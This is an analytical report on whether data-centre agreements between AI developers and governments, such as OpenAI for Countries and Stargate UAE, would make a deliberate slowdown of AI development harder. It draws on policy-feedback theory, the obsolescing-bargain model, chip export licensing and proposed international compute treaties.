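# Do AI data-centre deals with governments make AI development harder to slow?

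## How a deal with a host government could make a slowdown harder

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), depend on data centres full of specialised chips. The largest use as much electricity as a city. Governments helped to put together the sites for many of these data centres. National governments sign agreements with OpenAI through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and US states and counties compete for sites with tax breaks. The details vary, but the developer or its partners generally get land, power, permits, tax relief or capital. The host government, meaning the national, state or local government with authority over the site, gets promises of jobs and tax revenue. Outside the United States, it is often also promised "sovereign compute", which is computing capacity inside the country that its government expects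 to control, or at least to have assured access to.

Developers care most about speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modelled the returns on data centres in different countries and found that tax incentives and energy costs mattered less than how quickly a site could start running. It estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay double US power prices to open a year sooner. Developers' hurry makes governments hurry too. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* describes an often secretive contest in which states and localities fear missing out, and local officials rush through negotiations on power, permits and incentives, often adding community benefits only at the end. A government is especially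 likely to want to change terms it settled in a hurry, so it helps to know in advance what the consequences would be.

A decision to slow AI down would be one reason to revisit these deals. Developers improve their models largely by scaling, which means using ever more computing power to train and run them. A slowdown is any deliberate limit on scaling, whoever imposes it. Political lock-in exists when past commitments make a change of policy harder, though not impossible. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the term more strictly, for a past choice that puts the alternatives out of reach. That definition would rule out lock-in too quickly, since governments do repeal tax breaks and cancel projects. Under the weaker definition, the question is how much harder a slowdown would be for a government that signed a deal than if it had never signed. This is difficult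 to judge, because a country with no data centre deal might still oppose a slowdown simply because it wants better AI.

### Four channels

The most familiar way a deal can make a slowdown harder is by giving people a stake in it. The developer, builders, utilities, landowners and a county that has already budgeted the tax receipts all have reason to defend the arrangement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the political influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and notes that large investments such as the current data centre build-out are based on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. Barnett classes company influence as reversible, but society's growing dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt the race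 to superintelligence, so he probably has more reason to overstate the permanence of these obstacles than to understate it.

A contract can bind a government that has changed its mind, even if no one is lobbying it. A government that breaks an agreement may owe compensation or spend years in court. How much it owes depends partly on the terms and partly on who will help the investor enforce them. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, Kennecott, an American company that had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investments. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic allies and got nothing. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) takes this comparison from Theodore Moran's research on the industry.

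A small host can face legal costs even if it hasn't agreed to anything. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead, according to Schneier and Sanders in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*. They add that local campaigns tend to defeat speculative, early-stage proposals but lose to advanced, well-funded ones. If that is right, it is easiest for a host to refuse early, perhaps before most residents have heard of the project.

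Breaking a deal could also damage a government's reputation for keeping its word. If it withdraws a permit or a tax break after a company has spent the money, the next investor, even one outside AI, may ask for better terms or go elsewhere. Countries and states that depend on outside investment have the most to lose. The size of the effect is guesswork, because investors who quietly stay away leave no record. The effect probably also depends on how the government reverses course. Slowing down alongside other governments under a treaty would look less arbitrary than doing so alone.

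The last way a deal could make a slowdown harder is through diplomacy and defence. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates (mainly Stargate UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such projects could place strategically important American assets in a volatile region. Once a data centre is part of an alliance, a government that wants to stop it has to weigh the possible harm to everything else the two countries do together. Much of that harm would fall on the home government, the one with legal authority over the developer and its chips, which in most of these cases is the United States.

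### Leicht's argument about OpenAI

Anton Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, published in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* on 19 November 2025, gives an unusually direct version of the argument about people who gain. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had just suggested a federal "backstop" for the company in a newspaper interview. The White House ruled out a bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea. Leicht thought that OpenAI gained more from the impression that governments could not risk letting it fail than it would have from a bailout itself.

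He argues, roughly, that AI developers need continuing favours from government on copyright, energy and permits, and that without them progress would slow or move abroad. Those favours are getting harder to defend as AI grows more unpopular. In his view, a company can protect them by becoming so entangled with the rest of the economy that ending support would hurt many others. Deals help because they "create stakeholders invested in OpenAI's survival". These include chip suppliers, corporate customers and foreign governments that are counting on OpenAI for Countries for software or infrastructure. If OpenAI were in trouble, those governments might lobby Washington on its behalf. On this account, a foreign host matters more for the pressure it could put on the US government, which controls the chips, than for what it would do on its own territory.

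Leicht had three reservations. First, governments rescue large firms for their political weight, and he thought OpenAI's jobs gave it little. The carmakers rescued in 2008–09 employed a great many people in Michigan, a swing state, whereas OpenAI employs comparatively few, mostly in California. Second, many of the assets would survive the company. Other users could take over the existing data centres, and much of the money had only been committed, to data centres not yet built and chips not yet shipped. Third, AI was so unpopular that a bailout might damage the politicians who delivered it.

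All of this concerns a financial bust rather than a deliberate slowdown. The shortage of jobs applies to a slowdown in much the same way; Schneier and Sanders say that data centres themselves produce very few. Unpopularity also applies, at least where voters have turned against data centres, as they did in several US states in 2026. How reusable the assets are depends on the slowdown's rules. If governments cap the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones, a finished data centre can still run those. A hall only half filled with chips would be much less useful if governments cut off the supply.

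Officials would most likely impose a slowdown because they had come to think AI was powerful and dangerous. A host government that agreed that AI was powerful might then see more strategic value in its data centre than before. Leicht expected a crash, by contrast, to discredit the claim that AI was too important to lose, because an industry that important should have met its revenue projections.

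### Two older ideas

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on "policy feedback", or how a policy changes the politics around it. In the simplest mechanism, a programme creates benefits, which Pierson calls spoils, and the recipients organise to protect and enlarge them. After early improvements to Civil War pensions in the United States, for example, veterans organised and demanded still better ones. A sales-tax exemption on servers for data centre operators is a spoil in this sense, and its beneficiaries are few, rich and well advised.

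Pierson also described how a policy can become hard to reverse without anyone lobbying for it. People and firms make plans around the policy, and those plans make other policies harder to adopt. Under US Social Security, each working generation pays for the pensions of the one before. To move to private savings, current workers would have to pay twice, once for their parents' retirement and once for their own. This put large-scale privatisation out of Ronald Reagan's reach, while Margaret Thatcher, who faced no mature scheme of that kind, shifted pension policy a long way towards private provision. Pierson borrowed from the economist Brian Arthur a list of conditions under which early choices tend to last: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, gains from doing what others do, and expectations that an option will win. Data centres plainly meet the condition on set-up costs, given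 the substations and power lines they need. Otherwise they resemble a pension system only loosely, because a county may come to rely on the tax receipts but few of its residents will have made long-term plans that depend on the data centre.

Pierson's review gives two reasons to doubt that deals entrench themselves automatically. First, new policies can mobilise opponents as well as supporters. In the early 1970s, American regulation led businesses in many industries to form or revive organisations to fight it. Second, the evidence for feedback was mostly a collection of good examples, and nobody knew how common the effect was or when to expect it.

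Raymond Vernon, who ran Harvard's research project on multinational companies, had described the opposite shift in his book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He called it the obsolescing bargain, and Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, traces the idea to his work on natural resources. Before it invests, a mining or oil company can choose among several countries, so governments have to court it. Once it has dug the mine or drilled the well, it cannot take its investment away. Profits flow abroad, local firms learn the trade, and the original terms begin to look too generous. The host's attitude becomes, in Vernon's phrase, "What have you done for me lately?" The government then raises taxes or adds conditions, and in some cases takes over the whole business.

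The idea held up well in mining and oil but less well elsewhere. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that companies and governments did bargain as the model predicted, but that power in manufacturing had no inherent tendency to shift to the host government. According to one study summarised by Eden and colleagues, Mexico had the most leverage over foreign carmakers before they entered the country. Once the carmakers had local suppliers and customers, their power grew, and the promise of further technology kept the government interested. By 2004, most scholars of international business thought that such bargains seldom became obsolete.

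Like a mine, a data centre has land, a building and a grid connection that will stay where they are, but like a car plant it needs constant renewal from abroad, which supplies the chips, the models and often the customers. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare sovereign AI with the oil concessions of the twentieth-century Middle East and point to a large difference: oil companies came for something the host already had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. A government that seized a data centre would own ageing chips and depend on foreign suppliers to replace them. If the Carnegie Endowment is right that developers chiefly want speed, the host has also used up its strongest leverage by the day the site opens, because it has already delivered most of what they came for. This suggests that the bargain will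 shift in the host's favour less than it did in copper mining, though the host keeps some leverage over later decisions, such as permits for an expansion or tax relief on replacement servers.

Policy feedback concerns whether a government will want to change course, while the obsolescing bargain concerns whether it can. Hosts with power over an investor have usually used it to take a larger share of the proceeds, which gives them more to lose if the plant stops. So even a fully obsolesced bargain could leave a host able to restrict a data centre but unwilling to do so.

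### Four kinds of slowdown

The effect of a deal also depends on who is slowing development. A developer may cut back on its own, for commercial reasons or out of caution, as OpenAI did when it withdrew from planned sites in Britain and Norway. The host government's wishes then matter only as far as the agreement gives it a remedy.

A host government may restrict data-centre construction, but one acting alone may do little to slow scaling if companies can build elsewhere. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Singapore introduced a temporary ban on new data centres in 2019, and that on 6 April 2026 the Maine House of Representatives passed a bill that would stop the construction of large ones until November 2027. *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) cites Singapore in explaining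 how emerging markets take overflow from places that have filled up.

A home government may restrict chips or models. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres in the United States. According to a summary from Sanders's office, which a commenter quotes beneath *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, the bill would also ban exports of advanced American AI chips to any country without laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Foreign hosts would have no vote on such a measure, and a data centre on their own soil might protect them less than they suppose. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects,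 but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 percent by value. The US government may be able to reach these sites through the companies that run them. The figures are rough, since many projects had no identifiable operator and the survey predates OpenAI for Countries.

The most ambitious slowdown would be an international agreement that capped training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft of one. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), slightly fewer than some near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about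 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing AI, so a host's data centre could keep running, but with inspectors inside and without the growth its backers had paid for. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

They do expect that if the United States and China led, nearly every other country would follow, with sanctions for the reluctant. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, thinks this far too hopeful. A single country that stayed out could become a "compute haven", and it would have a reason to stay out if it could attract all the AI investment. Barnett, who wants a pause to be possible, shares part of the worry, because a treaty has to satisfy more governments as more countries develop AI. The main check on a country that stays out is its supply of chips.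 A handful of factories make almost all advanced chips, so a country outside the treaty could soon be unable to get new ones. Leicht replies that supply chains move over time and that chips already in circulation can be gathered in one place. On either view, a government that already has a large data centre full of recent chips is better placed to hold out than one that has signed a plan for a data centre but hasn't built it.

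### What to ask of each case

The effect of a deal depends on its details, so it helps to ask the same questions of each one. What did the developer promise in jobs, money or computing capacity, and how much of it has arrived? What binds the parties? A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intentions, often without legal force, while an offtake agreement commits a customer to rent or buy a data centre's capacity. Who can leave, and at whose expense? Who would lose if scaling slowed, and do they have any influence over the government that would decide? Has anyone tested the deal by withdrawing from it, trying to repeal it or putting it to a vote, and what happened? Pierson observed that lock-in often appears as an absence of conflict, because nobody bothers to propose the alternative, and that an analyst therefore needs a comparable case where lock-in did not occur.

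## OpenAI for Countries: what governments are offered and what they sign

OpenAI for Countries ranges from large data centres to ChatGPT accounts for schoolteachers, so some partners would lose far more from a slowdown than others. The programme grew out of Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX aim to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, traced the idea to the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where several countries showed interest in having their own Stargate.

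### What OpenAI offers and what it wants back

OpenAI (2025) published its terms on 7 May 2025. It would help partner countries build data centres at home, supply a ChatGPT customised for local languages and public services, keep improving its security and safety controls, and raise national start-up funds from local and OpenAI money. Partners would in turn invest in "expanding the global Stargate Project". OpenAI did not specify where this money would go, but it may have been meant for American sites, since Stargate's first campus was then under way in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase and promised to coordinate with the US government.

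The investment clause could create more lock-in than anything else in the offer, because a government that owns part of Stargate profits directly when demand for computing grows. Few governments seem to have taken it up. Abu Dhabi has a stake through MGX, but OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which describes each of the eleven partnerships of January 2026, mentions no government putting money into Stargate outside its own borders.

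OpenAI also had commercial reasons to go abroad. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called global expansion one key to making the company's massive investments pay off. The day after the launch, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from the chips to the applications (Hendrix, *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, 2025). This fits Leicht's argument that foreign governments could become OpenAI's advocates in Washington, though they would only do so if they had a lot to lose.

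Since then the offer has shifted towards things like training courses, which a government can drop much more easily than a half-built data centre. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, took over the programme in December 2025. The following month, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced new options in education, health, skills training, cybersecurity, disaster response and support for start-ups. OpenAI hasn't given up on building data centres, though, and Osborne has courted Canada for them.

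### Who has signed what

Eleven countries had joined by January 2026. Malta, Singapore and Chile have signed since, which makes at least fourteen, or fifteen with India, where OpenAI's first partner was a company rather than the government. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), found 18 initiatives by June 2026. The study's count is higher partly because it includes countries that had joined only the education programme. About half of the initiatives involved Stargate, and six concerned education alone.

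The agreements fall into three rough groups, based on how much the parties have committed. Most of the descriptions come from OpenAI, which has reason to make each partnership sound substantial.

| Kind of agreement | Country | What OpenAI and its partners announced |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre with a named customer | United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, with OpenAI as first customer |
| | Norway | Stargate Norway, with OpenAI as first customer until it withdrew |
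| | India | 100 MW from Tata, perhaps rising to 1 GW, with OpenAI as first customer |
| Plans for computing capacity | Australia | A$7 billion campus in Sydney, which the data-centre company NEXTDC will develop |
| | South Korea | New capacity with Samsung and SK |
| | Argentina | New data-centre capacity |
| | United Kingdom | An infrastructure project that OpenAI later shelved |
| Services without construction | Germany | AI tools for government agencies through SAP's cloud |
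| | Estonia, Greece | ChatGPT Edu in schools |
| | Ireland, Italy | Training for small firms or workers, and help for start-ups |
| | Malta | A free year of ChatGPT Plus for citizens who finish a course |
| | Singapore | More than S$300 million from OpenAI for the local AI industry |
| | Chile | Non-binding memorandum on the civil service and start-ups |

OpenAI worked with other companies to build data centres in Norway and the UAE and agreed to become the centres' first customer, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. OpenAI makes this kind of promise to the data centre's owner, and the host government need not be a party to it.

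In India, for example, OpenAI will be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts. The Tata company had already disclosed plans to invest up to $7 billion in a gigawatt of capacity, according to Reuters' *India's Tata signs up OpenAI as customer for data centre business* (2026), so OpenAI's first order covers a tenth of what Tata hopes to build. If scaling slowed, Tata would have to find other tenants for the rest or leave it unbuilt. The Indian government would feel this mainly through complaints from Tata, which it would presumably listen to because Tata is one of the country's largest business groups.

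NEXTDC is in a similar position in Australia. It could rent its Sydney campus to other AI companies if OpenAI left, so a slowdown that reduced overall demand for computing would probably hurt it more than losing OpenAI would.

The Argentine plan is much vaguer. In its January report, OpenAI promises new capacity there but doesn't name a builder, a size or a date. Chile's science minister called Chile the first country in Latin America to sign up. The minister may have overlooked Argentina, or Argentina's government may never have signed anything comparable.

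OpenAI's plans with Samsung and SK in South Korea are called Stargate Korea, and OpenAI is also exploring a flood-warning system with the national water authority. South Korea has a lot to lose from an AI slowdown, mostly because Samsung and SK make much of the memory that AI chips need and would sell less of it if data-centre construction slowed anywhere in the world. The South Korean government would have that reason to object to a slowdown even without the OpenAI agreement, so the agreement probably gives it little extra reason.

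Germany's arrangement is for software rather than a new data centre. SAP, a German company, will offer OpenAI's models to public agencies through a cloud that must meet German rules on privacy and security. If OpenAI pulled out, SAP would still have the cloud and could probably run another company's model on it.

### Schools and subscriptions

Estonia has gone furthest in using OpenAI's products in public services. With the education ministry's AI Leap foundation, OpenAI has brought ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, into every secondary school. OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers were using it in May. In January, the company had said that over 60 percent of teachers used it every week for tasks such as planning lessons and grading work. The University of Tartu and Stanford are helping to study how this affects learning.

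Estonian schools would notice at once if OpenAI switched the service off, but Estonia has no data centre to keep in use under this agreement and no tax receipts to protect. A teacher who plans lessons with a 2026 model could still do so in 2028 if OpenAI kept the model running. The same applies to Greece, where OpenAI began with a pilot among upper-secondary teachers, and to Ireland, where OpenAI and a government department planned AI training for small businesses.

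Malta's agreement is more likely to create a group of voters who want it to continue. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in May, citizens who complete a University of Malta course get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, free for a year. When the year ends, some of them may expect the government to renew it. The recipients of government benefits whom Pierson describes behaved similarly, but the Maltese would be defending a subscription that they could keep under most kinds of slowdown.

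OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). If a slowdown hurt OpenAI's finances, Singapore could lose whatever the company had not yet spent, but the loss would be small for a rich state.

### Chile's three pages

A government can join the programme without promising much, as Chile did in November 2026. The Chilean newspaper *El Mercurio* obtained the memorandum, and Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026) carries its account. Altman and the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed the three-page document. The two sides will explore using tools such as ChatGPT in public administration, train civil servants and support start-ups. The memorandum contains no commitment to invest,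 buy a minimum amount or build anything in Chile, and any purchase of services needs a separate agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026) describes it as a non-binding pact whose details will come later.

OpenAI's representatives will join monthly working groups with the ministry, which should give the company an early view of what the Chilean state might buy. If contracts follow, Chile could gradually become more dependent on OpenAI through a series of decisions, each too small to attract much attention.

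The Chilean agreement did attract attention. Gael Yeomans, a left-wing deputy, asked whether OpenAI would get access to Chileans' data, and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company with so few ethics. California had just sued OpenAI over alleged safety failures. The Chilean government's spokesman had also admitted that Lincolao's ministry was not working as hoped. Because the agreement rests on one minister who is under pressure, it could lapse without anyone cancelling it.

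Cancelling the memorandum might still cause minor diplomatic friction. OpenAI says a US Commerce Department programme supports the partnership. As Constantin explains, the programme helps American AI companies win deals abroad. A later Chilean government that dropped the memorandum would owe OpenAI nothing under its terms, but might have to explain the decision to the US government. The Commerce Department would also be undoing some of its own work if it ever had to cut Chile off.

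### The argument over sovereign compute

OpenAI presents much of this as a form of sovereignty. At an event covered by Fortune (2025), OpenAI executive Jason Kwon described the division of labour by saying, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." Partners can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and needs, but Meinhardt and colleagues point out that they cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI argues that most countries could not build a frontier model anyway, so they should aim for the best-adapted access they can get.

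The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, starts from the same premise. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. Only 32 countries have any data centres built specifically for AI. Almost no country can therefore be fully self-sufficient, and a government that insists on trying may end up with worse AI and less influence. Song and colleagues instead advise governments to choose their dependencies deliberately, by keeping enough computing at home for critical services such as health care and national security, securing predictable access to the best foreign models, and insisting on systems that work with other suppliers' products.

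Song and colleagues have reservations about what OpenAI sells. They warn that "sovereignty as a service" can give a government the appearance of control while making it more dependent. They also worry that governments could get stuck with systems that are "prohibitively and politically costly to change". Their advice on self-sufficiency seems sound given the figures, but the word "predictable" is a weak point, because a government that chooses a foreign supplier can't choose how that supplier's home government will behave.

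Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament, is much less willing to trust Washington. In remarks that Hendrix quotes, she argues that by supporting the Trump administration, American technology companies are helping to undo an international order based on democracy and the rule of law. If she is right, a country that runs its schools and ministries on American AI risks the US government one day cutting off its access.

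Some evidence suggests that such a switch exists. Meinhardt and colleagues report that US export controls on Nvidia's chips caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which would be unnecessary if such an order were impossible. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, four of the five large companies in the study, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risks of buying from them.

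Meinhardt and colleagues also warn that partners could have "no viable exit" if OpenAI became the only route to frontier AI. That seems too pessimistic for a ministry that only pays for ChatGPT, since several companies sell capable models. The warning is more serious for a country with a Stargate data centre, which Meinhardt and colleagues expect to run only OpenAI's models. Most of the strong alternatives are also American, so a government that left OpenAI would often still depend on a company under US jurisdiction.

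This reach would help the US government impose a slowdown on its partners, but fear of being cut off also leads governments to buy capacity they expect to control themselves. Nvidia has led or supported what it calls AI factories, ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Under a slowdown agreement, inspectors would have to monitor each of these sites, and a government that bought one to escape American control might be especially reluctant to let them in.

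Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-weight models, which are a cheaper way to reduce dependence because anyone can download and run them without the developer's help. A ministry with such a model on its own servers could keep using it whatever OpenAI or the US government decided. It would also have less reason to oppose a slowdown, as long as the rules still allowed the use of existing models.

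### Does dependence create a demand for larger models?

A government depends on OpenAI if losing today's service would hurt. It has an interest in scaling only if it would also lose something when larger models came late or not at all, so it can depend heavily on the company and still have little interest in scaling. Critics of sovereign AI mostly describe the dependence, although a slowdown would mostly affect governments through their interest in scaling.

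OpenAI's figures suggest that many partners could wait for newer models. *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares ChatGPT users on the same paid plan and finds that those at the 95th percentile use about seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the typical user. Among active users with paid business accounts, 19 percent had never tried the data-analysis tool. OpenAI concludes that most countries fall far short of what existing systems make possible. If so, a government could improve its services for years by using its existing models better. The reasoning measure is crude because it counts how much text a model works through before answering, not how useful the answer is. The data are from around January 2026, and the gap has probably grown since then because the models have improved so quickly.

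A slowdown that capped the supply of computing would hurt these partners more than one that capped the training of new models. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 teachers sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month of a national rollout, or about 34 each, which is light use. If they and other users started handing long tasks to AI agents, they would all need far more computing. With no new data centres, prices would probably rise, and the poorer partners would be the first to cut back. That would give even a country where no data centres are being built a reason to want more of them somewhere.

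Other governments fear falling behind. Osborne tells them that a few countries may pull ahead "in ways that will be difficult to reverse", and OpenAI (2025) has written that governments asking for its help recognise that "infrastructure is destiny". A government that believes this will want more computing power from whoever can supply it. If OpenAI withdrew, the government would probably look for another supplier, so its deal with OpenAI would be more a result of its ambition than a cause of it.

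Such a government might still accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. Countries fall behind only relative to others, so a pause that held back the United States and China would give the rest time to use what already exists. They would have much more reason to resist a pause that stopped their own data centres but not their rivals'. However, a cap on new computing would also freeze the current distribution, with about 90 percent of capacity in two countries. A government that signed with OpenAI to get some of the remaining tenth might strongly object to stopping at that point.

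## Stargate UAE: chips, capital and an alliance

The United Arab Emirates has probably staked more on frontier AI than any of OpenAI's other partners. Stargate UAE, a data centre being built in Abu Dhabi, was the first OpenAI for Countries project. To get it, the Emirati government agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. In return, the US government agreed to sell the UAE chips that it had previously withheld. A slowdown in AI development would therefore disrupt a bargain between two governments as well as a building project.

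### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the 10-square-mile campus would have 5 gigawatts of data centres, more than anywhere else outside the United States, and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Nearly half the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for data centres there to serve them quickly.

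A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster with 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI's partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems and Cisco supplies networking and security, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the Emirati president's website. Reuters put the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion in a September 2026 investigation, which The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

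Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within a 5-gigawatt campus, and the two are at very different stages. The cluster has partners, a budget and OpenAI as its first customer. In October 2025, G42 was still "in deep discussions" about the other 4 gigawatts with American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, described those talks at a trade fair covered in MITSMR Middle East's *From Oil to AI* (2025). G42 told Varghese, in *New update on Stargate UAE*, that work on the first 200 megawatts was going quickly, but neither the rest of the cluster nor the wider campus had a confirmed completion date.

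### What each side gave

The UAE wanted chips above all. Washington had restricted sales of advanced technology to the country because of its close ties to China, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. China is also the UAE's largest trading partner, so the Emirati promise to cut AI ties with it was a real concession. Published accounts don't make clear how far the promise extends, for example whether it covers Chinese AI models that anyone can download.

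The other large concession was money. OpenAI described the deal as "dual investments", one in Abu Dhabi and one in Stargate's American sites, but did not say how much the UAE would put into the second. It also mentioned the UAE's pledge earlier in 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, which covers far more than AI. In a statement that Wccftech quotes in *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the UAE said its investments in AI infrastructure, energy and manufacturing would create thousands of jobs across America. Unusually, the host is promising jobs to the developer's home country, which gives some American politicians a reason of their own to preserve the deal.

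The UAE also accepted limits on who may use the campus. It promised strict measures against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips or computing power to people the United States has not approved, and the two governments agreed to strengthen checks on customers' identities. The Commerce Department said the campus's computing power was only for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said Stargate UAE is big enough to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Both statements can be true if the agencies are customers of an American cloud. But that is a weak form of sovereign compute, because the UAE owns the land and buildings while the US government has a say over what goes into them and who may use them.

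OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* adds that an enhanced version would be free. This part of the deal probably matters least to whether AI development can be slowed, since OpenAI could keep serving today's models from data centres elsewhere.

### The licences of 2025

The presidents announced the campus before their officials had agreed how to protect the chips. In June 2025, people familiar with the matter said US officials had yet to settle the security conditions for exporting the chips or how to enforce the agreement. G42 kept building. Al Kaissi dismissed the doubts when asked about them in October, and said he visited Washington regularly to maintain good relations.

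The wait ended in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said the UAE had only a "couple of thousand" such chips and compared the new allowance to speeding up from 5 kilometres an hour to about 250 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). He had reason to welcome the decision because Mubadala is one of G42's backers.

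For a project of this size, though, 35,000 chips is not many. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. A megawatt can therefore run roughly 510 chips, and the allowance covers only part of even the first stage:

| Stage | Chips it could run | Share covered by 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | About 100,000 | About a third |
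| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | About 510,000 | About 7 percent |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | About 2.6 million | Just over 1 percent |

These numbers are rough, because cooling takes some of the power, which reduces the number of chips the campus can run, and later generations of chips will draw different amounts. American companies at the campus may also hold their own export licences, so G42's allowance may not be the campus's whole supply. Even so, the UAE would need many more approvals to fill the campus, and more again to replace the first chips when they wear out or become outdated.

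Washington has kept its control by approving chips in batches. It could slow the project by delaying the next licence, without revoking anything, and this would do much less diplomatic damage than a public refusal. In 2025 the UAE waited about six months for chip approvals after a presidential ceremony, and responded with visits and further construction.

The Emiratis were patient while they had a promise from the American president and every reason to expect the chips. A government in that position can tolerate a long delay, but it might behave quite differently if it thought the answer had become no. Still, the episode shows that an announcement at the highest level did not take the decision away from the export-control officials.

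### The war of 2026

The project next faced a military threat. War broke out in February 2026, and Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had still not fully recovered in September.

Brookings had warned about the region's volatility, and in April, within a year of the agreement, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. A map in the video purported to show the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. Reuters did not report any damage to the Stargate site.

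State-backed Emirati companies kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. But in September Reuters, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported that the UAE was quietly revising the plan. Four of them said the single campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

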